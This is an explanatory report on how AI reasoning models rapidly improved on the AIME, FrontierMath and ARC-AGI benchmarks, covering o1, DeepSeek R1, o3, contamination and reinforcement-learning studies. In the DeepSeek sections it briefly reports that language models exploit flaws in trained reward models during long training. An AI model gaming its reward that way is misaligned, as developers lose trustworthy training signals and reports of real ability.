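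Reranking uses a second program to score the attempts and pick the highest-scoring one, so it can select a correct answer even when few attempts are correct. Its accuracy can at best equal pass@k, and how close it gets depends on how well the scoring program recognises a good solution.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI gave these scores on the 2024 AIME:

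| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers | Best-scored of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | – |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | – |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

The 12% that OpenAI quoted for GPT-4o in the text of its announcement lies between the two GPT-4o figures in the table.

With one attempt each, o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o. Voting across repeated attempts added 4 points for GPT-4o and 9 for o1, so sampling the older model more often would not have closed the gap. The gap reflects both better training and longer reasoning, because OpenAI ran o1 at its highest test-time compute setting.

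OpenAI also wrote that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States. That ranking depends on o1's average score of 13.9 out of 15, which took 1,000 attempts per problem and a scoring program to choose among them. With one attempt per problem, as in the real exam, o1 averaged 11.1.

Two plots in the announcement show o1's single-attempt AIME accuracy rising smoothly with computation, one for training and one for test time. OpenAI could thus raise the score either by training the model for longer or by letting it reason for longer. The computation axis is logarithmic in both plots, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last.

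The gains were uneven across subjects. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, up from GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 69.2% in biology, up from 61.6%. People who compared answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview preferred o1-preview by a large margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. *Understanding AI* attributed this pattern to OpenAI's focus on problems with objectively right answers that a computer can check. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published neither its algorithm nor its training problems, and hid o1's full chains of thought from users.

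### DeepSeek's open replication

In January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company trained them, which supplied much of the missing detail. The results show that reinforcement learning on checked answers is enough to reach o1's level on the AIME, but they do not show that OpenAI used the same method.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek skipped the usual next step, training on worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt told the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each in a marked place.

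The training material included about 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests up to international olympiads, along with tens of thousands of questions in programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. In mathematics, it rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for following the format. The company avoided trained reward models here because it had seen language models exploit flaws in such reward models during long training, which is known as reward hacking.

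Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts. Over 10,400 steps, that came to about 5.3 million attempts, all of which a program could grade without human help.

R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are slightly above o1's and well above the average of the students who took the exam. The exam had been public for months when DeepSeek released the base model in December 2024, so the pretraining text may have included the answers. That alone cannot explain the rise, because the model had already been trained on that text when it scored 15.6%. But reinforcement learning could have made partly memorized solutions easier to retrieve.

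R1-Zero's responses also grew longer, until it was writing thousands of tokens per problem, even though DeepSeek had not rewarded length. This was most likely because attempts with room for checking and second tries reached the right answer more often, so the algorithm reinforced them. Both length and accuracy then jumped at step 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

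DeepSeek highlights what it calls an "aha moment", when a partly trained version of its model wrote "Wait, wait" in the middle of an algebra problem and began to re-examine its steps. Around that stage of training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reasoning. This shows that the model's writing changed, but not how often re-examining its steps corrected an error. The model could also have picked up the habit from its pretraining text, which DeepSeek acknowledges contained a great deal of worked reasoning and some answers written by OpenAI's models. In 2025, researchers ran experiments to test how much reasoning training added new ability and how much it brought out ability the model already had.

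GRPO alone does not explain the jump. In *DeepSeekMath*, a year earlier, DeepSeek had used it on a model with 7 billion parameters, and the MATH score rose only from 46.8% to 51.7%. That model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, and a trained reward model graded its attempts. R1-Zero had a far larger base model, an exact check on its answers and a token limit at least 32 times as high. The comparison shows that a method can give modest results until the conditions around it improve, but not which change mattered most, because DeepSeek made them all together.

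R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people and another language model rewrite them more readably, and trained the base model to imitate thousands of such examples. The resulting model already scored 59.0% on the AIME, so a few thousand examples had passed on much of a way of reasoning that had taken millions of attempts to find. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. After another round of imitation, on about 800,000 examples, and another of reinforcement learning, the finished R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also used such examples to improve several smaller models, which helps explain how this kind of advance can spread quickly from one model to others.

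R1 improved much less where checking was slow or unreliable. Testing a change to real software takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model. Writing and general helpfulness had no exact check, so DeepSeek had to use trained reward models. It confined them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation, all of which were available for competition mathematics.

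### o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, in the same announcement as its ARC result, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, equivalent to 29 of 30 problems. That score left little room for improvement, so o3's 25% on FrontierMath was more informative. FrontierMath is a much harder test, on which earlier models had scored below 2%.

The research organisation Epoch AI had introduced FrontierMath the month before. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest ones several days. The model may run programs while it works. It submits its answer as a short program that returns a number or other mathematical object, and scores one point if the result is correct and none otherwise. FrontierMath, like the AIME, requires no proof.

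That makes a high score hard to interpret. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commentary from early 2025, suggested that many of the problems o3 solved needed few new ideas. If a later model raised the score from 30% to 60%, outsiders could not tell whether it was reasoning at a higher level or had solved more of the easy problems, because nearly all the problems are secret. The time a problem takes an expert is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a machine, which may already have learned the relevant theory and can calculate quickly.

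OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested the released model and found that it solved only about 10% of FrontierMath, 15 points below the score OpenAI had reported. Crouse (2025) cited the gap in *OpenAI's o3* as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. OpenAI had probably used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. With sets of those sizes, the gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

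BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports several possible reasons Epoch AI gave for the difference in scores. OpenAI may have used a better harness (the software around the model in a test) or more test-time compute, and the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, also said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use.

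These reasons fit what OpenAI had shown for o1, whose accuracy depended heavily on test-time compute. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. The December figure is best read as what OpenAI could achieve with a setup that used a lot of compute, and the April figure as what a customer could expect.

Epoch AI also acknowledged, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had access to many of them before it announced o3 and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI's lower score is not evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, because the model and test conditions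 had also changed. But a verbal promise is a weak safeguard, and the 25% score would have been more convincing if Epoch AI had measured it on problems OpenAI had never seen.

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 135 of the benchmark's problems and removed 12 others, which together made up 42% of the total. Some of the errors may have caused earlier models' correct answers to be marked wrong, so scores from before and after the correction are only loosely comparable.

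Progress continued in 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems that various systems had solved at least once over many runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 46% in 32 runs, including only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 49% in 16 runs, including 14 such problems. More attempts with the same model were adding few new solutions, while a new tool added more.

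By late 2026 the best models had little room left to improve on either test. Top scores on the AIME had been close to the maximum since 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI has moved on to questions that mathematicians have not answered. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four solved none.

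## December 2024: o3 and the first ARC benchmark

The training that raised o1's AIME scores far above GPT-4o's at first improved its ARC scores much less. When ARC Prize ran o1-preview on the semi-private tasks in September 2024, it scored 18%, only slightly above the 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model. It was also slow, taking 70 hours on the 400 public evaluation tasks, while GPT-4o and Claude each took 30 minutes. OpenAI released the full o1, which had scored 74% on the AIME, on 5 December. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists its ARC scores as 20.5%, 31% and 35% at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

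ARC Prize's explanation in September was that o1 had practised on huge numbers of machine-written chains of thought and could reuse their patterns of reasoning. This helps with competition problems, many of which can be solved with familiar methods, but Chollet had designed each ARC task to need a new method. ARC Prize described the change as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. It expected models like o1 to keep struggling with problems that need new reasoning, and concluded that AI still needed new ideas. Fourteen weeks later, o3 solved three quarters of the semi-private tasks.

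### The test

ARC Prize tested an unreleased version of o3, now known as o3-preview, at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose. The model made 6 attempts, or samples, at each task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) understood this to mean that the system ran the same prompt independently that many times and submitted the most common answer.

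| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | $1,900 |

The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version. They are the token counts multiplied by $80 per million tokens, the price of the later o3-pro, which ARC Prize adopted in December 2025. ARC Prize's table still shows $167 for the third row, apparently left over from an earlier price. The original estimates for the semi-private tasks were about $20 and $3,460, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) still used them. For some months before adopting the o3-pro price, ARC Prize used the price of o1-pro, which made the figures about ten times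 higher than the original estimates. Paying a person to solve a task would cost about $5.

Going from 6 to 1,024 samples took about 172 times as much computation, or 7.4 doublings, and added only 11.8 points. That is 1.6 points per doubling, about half of what Greenblatt got from GPT-4o. One reason for the smaller gain is that o3 had fewer tasks left to solve. Another is that voting doesn't help on tasks where the model's most common answer is wrong.

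The 87.5% was above the grand-prize threshold of 85%, but the competition's ban on internet access excluded o3, as it had excluded GPT-4o.

### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, which Mitchell gives as 300 of the 400 tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which, taken literally, would include tasks outside that set. The first description is probably right, because it is more specific and was made closer to the time of the test. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison.

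A forum post titled *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argues that the training probably accounts for most of the score, since OpenAI would otherwise have published a result without it. The suspicion is fair, but it is based only on OpenAI's silence. Developers could use the training tasks, and competitors had used far more material. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the team that scored 47.5% with test-time training and program search had trained on 400,000 artificial puzzles. If practice material were enough, that team should have beaten o3.

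Mitchell's complaint was about what the test measured. ARC had interested her because solvers were supposed to need little computation and no training on such puzzles. The 2024 competition winners had already relied on both such training and a lot of computation, and so did o3.

### Chollet's account of how o3 worked

Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, called the result "a genuine breakthrough", but said he did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of small programs absorbed from text. A prompt retrieves one of these programs and applies it, so the model fails when a puzzle needs a program it has not stored. Solving such a puzzle means combining known pieces into a new program, which Chollet thought o3 could do.

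On his account, each chain of thought is a program in plain English, and o3 searches through many possible chains for every puzzle while a second model judges which look promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which looks ahead through possible moves. One weakness he pointed out is that only another model can judge a program in plain English, and that model may be wrong about unfamiliar puzzles, whereas a computer can run a Python program on the example grids and see whether it works.

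Chollet made clear that much of this was guesswork. ARC Prize had observed the scores, the number of samples, the tokens and the running time, but not a search or a second model. Chollet also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without them, though it scored only 14% on ARC.

In *OpenAI's o3: The grand finale of AI in 2024*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected the idea that o3 used search. He thought the simplest explanation was that o3 was the same kind of model as o1, with more reinforcement learning and probably a larger base model, plus a majority vote. He noted that OpenAI employees had described o3 similarly.

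The token counts fit Lambert's view. On the semi-private tasks, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the expensive run made more attempts rather than longer ones. On the public tasks, the expensive run's samples were shorter. Each attempt could still have included a search, but the figures can be explained without one.

The disagreement affects whether other jumps can be predicted. If o3 contained a new mechanism, nobody outside OpenAI could have foreseen its score from o1's. If Lambert was right, OpenAI got the score by scaling up a method it had announced in September, and ARC Prize had been wrong about how far that method could go. Chollet and Lambert agreed that larger models with more pretraining would not have been enough.

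Pfister and Jud took Chollet's description of a search as fact and drew a harsher conclusion from it. They argued that o3 succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, which they did not count as intelligence. This criticism fits the 87.5% score better than the 75.7%, which took only six samples per task. However o3 works, they are right that an ARC puzzle comes with examples on which a solver can check a rule before answering, so a wrong guess at that stage does no harm. Someone learning to drive can't safely try out every idea. Weak spots of that sort may not close the way ARC did unless developers can build a good enough simulation for AI to practise in.

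### The puzzles o3 failed

Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed 34 of the 400 public tasks. Many of these are easy for people. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) tried a range of models and methods on them and found that other programs can solve some.

Mikel Bober-Irizar (2024), in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, found that failures were strongly related to a task's size, measured by the total number of cells in its example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. o3 coped with up to perhaps 4,096. People's success rates, which he took from the study by LeGris and colleagues, did not depend on size. o3 did better than the average person on small grids and worse on the largest.

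The likely cause is that a model reads the grid as one long line of digits, so two vertically adjacent cells may be dozens of tokens apart. The model also has to keep track of its position in the grid as it writes the answer. In several failures, o3 seemed to find the rule but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

Bober-Irizar had no access to o3, so he tested this idea on the smaller o1-mini. He took 39 tasks that o1-mini had solved on the first try and doubled every row and column, so that each cell became a two-by-two block. Each task's rule stayed the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Chance explains little of that drop. o1-mini had originally solved 57 tasks for ARC Prize, and it failed about a third of them when the test was simply repeated, leaving these 39. It failed four fifths of the 39 when the grids were enlarged. Wang, Huang and colleagues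 (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, likewise trace much of the trouble that image-reading models have with ARC to perception.

This could make the jump look more sudden than the improvement behind it. Most ARC tasks have around 1,024 cells in their examples. If models steadily become able to handle larger grids, their scores will stay low until they can handle that many cells and then rise sharply. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3's gain.

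Mitchell had wondered whether o3 used the general ideas the puzzles were designed around, and her group later tested the released o3 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* reports that o3 got 77% right with one attempt per puzzle, compared with 73% for people. The group also asked for the rule behind each answer. When o3 could run Python code, it scored 76%, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people.

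One puzzle, for example, required removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fit the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it gave a wrong answer on the test grid. The comparison with people is imperfect because they saw pictures without numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. Still, o3's score overstates how often it found the intended idea.

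### How abrupt the jump was

OpenAI's general models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, or 1.25 points a year. With 6 samples per task, o3 scored 70.7 points more than GPT-4o. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken

70.7 / 1.25 ≈ 57 years

and it came in seven months. But the figure is fragile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also available by mid-2024, scored 14%. Counting from GPT-3 to Claude gives 3.5 points a year and a remaining gap of 61.7 points, which makes 18 years. When all the earlier scores are close to zero, a few points either way change the answer enormously.

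The gain to 75.7% is even smaller when measured from other baselines. The last column of this table shows how long it would have taken if each baseline had kept rising at its earlier pace.

| Baseline in December 2024 | Score | Gain to o3 with 6 samples | Gain to o3 with 1,024 samples | Time at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 70.7 | 82.5 | 57 years |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 40.7 | 52.5 | 9 months |
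| Berman's program search | 53.6% | 22.1 | 33.9 | 3 years |
| Combined competition entries | 81% (private tasks) | −5.3 | 6.5 | none |

The pace for o1 is its 30-point rise from GPT-4o in just under seven months. The pace for Berman's entry is the rise in the best single result since Wind's 20.6% in 2020. MindsAI's 55.5%, the best score in the competition itself, would give a similar gap of about 20 points, though that score was on the private tasks.

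Berman's result is the most useful of these for judging what o3 added, because it comes from the same 100 tasks at almost the same cost. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts that cost at about $29 per task, compared with $27 for o3. Yet o3 solved 22 more of the tasks, and it did so from a simple prompt, without Berman's rounds of program-writing.

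o3 did not clearly outscore the combined entries. With 6 samples it scored lower than they did. With 1,024 samples it scored 6.5 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, because the two scores come from different sets of 100 tasks each. According to Chollet and colleagues, the 2020 entries together could already solve 49% of the private tasks. No single entry could match the combined result, and many entries were built only for ARC. Still, the combined result shows that by December 2024 few kinds of ARC-AGI-1 puzzle were beyond every known method.

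Percentage points are also misleading near the bottom of the scale. The odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about tenfold from GPT-4o to o1 and about sixfold from o1 to o3. By that measure, the larger improvement was from GPT-4o to o1, when ARC Prize was still describing o1's results as modest.

Scores jumped very abruptly for general-purpose models given a plain prompt and fairly abruptly for the best single system, but barely jumped for all known methods combined. For early warning that another weak spot is about to close, it helps to look at what specialised systems can already do there, as well as at the latest chatbot's score.

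### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize measured 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the same semi-private tasks. The medium score includes 7 tasks marked wrong because the model returned no answer. At high effort, o3 answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not treat that as a score, since the tasks o3 answered first were easier than the rest.

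The released o3 was a different model from the preview, used less computation and could read images. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the public tasks are widely available online. The released model's 53% suggests that deliberate training on ARC tasks was not necessary for most of the rise from GPT-4o's 5%. The score does not show how much that training contributed to the preview's further 23 points, because the two versions also differed in model and computation.

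The models available to customers improved at an almost even pace, scoring 5% in May 2024, 35% in December and 53% in April 2025, or a little over 4 points a month in both intervals. The trend is rough because it rests on three models at different effort levels, but it has no sudden leap in December. The leap came from a preview with a computing budget that OpenAI did not offer to customers.

That budget soon stopped being necessary. Vahdati and colleagues fitted a curve to the costs of ten systems, found that each tenfold increase in spending raised the score by about 15 points, and judged that reaching a perfect score this way would be prohibitively expensive. Their curve describes the effect of spending more at a given time, and newer models scored higher for the same money. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported in a note quoted on Simon Willison's weblog that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored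 90.5% for $11.64 per task, about 390 times cheaper than the expensive o3 run a year before. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 84.7% for 17 cents per task, compared with the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people.

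## Experiments in 2025 on why the gains came so fast

OpenAI's models had made large gains on the AIME and ARC-AGI-1 within months. During 2025, researchers outside the company tried to find out why, helped by open models and by DeepSeek's published training method. One possibility was elicitation, meaning that pretrained models already had the ability and training only brought it out. Another was contamination, meaning that the models had already seen the test problems. A third was that developers had found a new kind of training that still used little compute, so they could scale it up very quickly. All three can be partly true, but they imply different speeds for closing the next weak spot.

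### Abilities the models already had

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, helps to distinguish an ability that a model lacks from one that it rarely shows. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. It fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, so

pass@64 = 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

A model that rarely solves a problem on a single attempt will very probably solve it at least once in 64. If it can never solve the problem, its chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) stays at zero for any k.

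To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers make n attempts, at least as many as k, and count the c correct ones. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

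*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare pretrained models with the same models after reinforcement learning on checked answers. Most were Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models generally overtook them. Over many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

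Training can have this effect by making a model more consistent. For example, an untrained model might solve each of two problems on 10% of its attempts, and training might raise this to 90% for one problem but lower it to zero for the other. The average score on a single attempt would rise from 10% to 45%. But given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

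In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

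The model became much more likely to solve a new problem on the first attempt, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell slightly. The gain still matters in practice, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

High pass@k scores on the AIME call for some caution, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the six problems they could judge, the untrained model had reasoned soundly at least once on five, and the trained model on four. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

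In a later experiment, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models both solved about 61%. The researchers then had the untrained model write solutions, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of the gain.

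Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one usually did, recovered 35%. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when to stop and check or take a different step, and a fixed rule could not reproduce that. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone, so accuracy can improve without reducing variety.

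The models in both studies were small, and their gains were modest. R1-Zero was far larger and gained far more on the AIME, and neither study shows that R1-Zero's gain came mainly from abilities it already had.

### Training on very few examples

A small amount of training might be enough to bring out an ability a model already has. *s1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 56.7% on the 2024 AIME after training on only 1,000 examples of reasoning collected from one of Google's reasoning models. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on the AIME with 817 examples. It proposes that a model needs only a few well-chosen examples if pretraining has given it the relevant knowledge and the examples show it how to use that knowledge.

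A thousand solutions are too few to teach a model much mathematics from scratch, but they can teach it a new way of working. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 did better than the same model without that training at every number of attempts, unlike models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Some of the ability behind the success of *s1* may therefore have come from the Google model, so we can't attribute it all to elicitation.

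Reinforcement learning on a single problem is a stricter test, because the model has no stronger one to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that such training could match training on thousands of problems, and concludes that the ability was already "buried in the base model". In later tests, the method often failed on models outside the Qwen family.

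### Evidence that training can add ability

Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. This does not directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who left open whether much more training would give a model abilities it did not start with.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training might keep a model within its old limits. The model never solves the problems that require a new approach, so it earns no reward on them. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can provide the structure that ordinary training lacks and take the model further.

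Partial credit is another way round the obstacle. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and five or ten steps, which no model could have seen. Models so rarely gave exact answers that the researchers rewarded them according to how close they came. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but Llama 3.1 did not. Sixteen attempts is a much easier standard than the 256 or more that Yue and colleagues used, so this is only moderate evidence of new ability. Still, Qwen had learned to chain together single steps it could already do, which is a large part of what competition mathematics requires.

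### Random rewards and memorised answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual algorithm, GRPO, but rewarded its answers at random instead of checking them. Surprisingly, its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

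Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had either the ability or the answers. Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Shao and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from Qwen alone, as many studies of reinforcement learning had done.

They first pointed to one of Qwen's habits, writing Python code as part of its reasoning even though it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, which were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, the share was over 90%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added

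0.25 × (60.9 − 28.0) ≈ 8 points

That is well short of 21, so the habit can't be the whole explanation.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clip. Wu and colleagues point out that a 20% clip never restrains a token that starts at 85%, because its probability would have to pass 102% before the clip took effect. The clip therefore restrains the model's uncertain choices more than its confident ones, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

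Qwen could recite parts of many test problems. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen could also complete 20% of the 2024 AIME problems, but none from 2025, which were too new for its training data. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen with random rewards on their new arithmetic problems, it no longer improved reliably. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but on the 2025 exam only rewards based on correct answers added more than 4.5 points.

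Some of the reported gains also started from an artificially low score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model does much worse in the chat format researchers often use to test it. Much of its apparent improvement on MATH-500 only brought it back to the score the untrained model could reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

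Memorisation does not explain every result. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, though only in some runs and only with versions of OLMo from late in its original training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also rejects contamination as the explanation, because its training problems were not among Qwen's listed sources. But Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test problems, which Qwen may still have seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

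### How much of the jump survives on fresh problems

Contamination clearly raised some AIME scores. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model solved 40% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 1% of those from 2025. Part of that gap could be due to the older exams being easier.

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs models on new competitions within hours or days of each contest (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). To allow for differences in difficulty between the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the project compared the scores of students of the same rank in each year. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison would predict, and an early Qwen reasoning model scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on the less famous Harvard–MIT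 Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

If contamination added 10 to 20 points to o1's score on the 2024 AIME and nothing to GPT-4o's, then 45 to 55 points of o1's 65-point lead were real, or roughly 70% to 85%. MathArena's range covers many models and is not specific to o1, so the true share could fall outside this estimate.

The results on HMMT point the same way. On the February 2025 tournament, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%, while o1, which also came out before the contest, scored much higher. Later in 2025, xAI's Grok 4 reached 92.5% and GPT-5 reached 88.3%, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of students. Both models came out after the contest and could have been trained on the problems. Even a new exam can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found close relatives of 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, mostly the easier ones.

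Contamination seems an even weaker explanation for the gains that followed. The IMO problems on which AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025 were new, and the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved in 2026 had no known solutions to memorise.

### A cheap kind of training that developers could scale

OpenAI had raised o1's AIME accuracy by multiplying the computation used in training. Such increases add little to the total while reinforcement learning is a small part of it. Suppose pretraining takes 99 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 100 to 109. Another tenfold increase takes it to 199, and a third to 1,099. A developer could make the first two increases as fast as its engineers could manage. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total computation. Progress would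 therefore be fast at first and then slow down, even if every tenfold increase remained equally useful.

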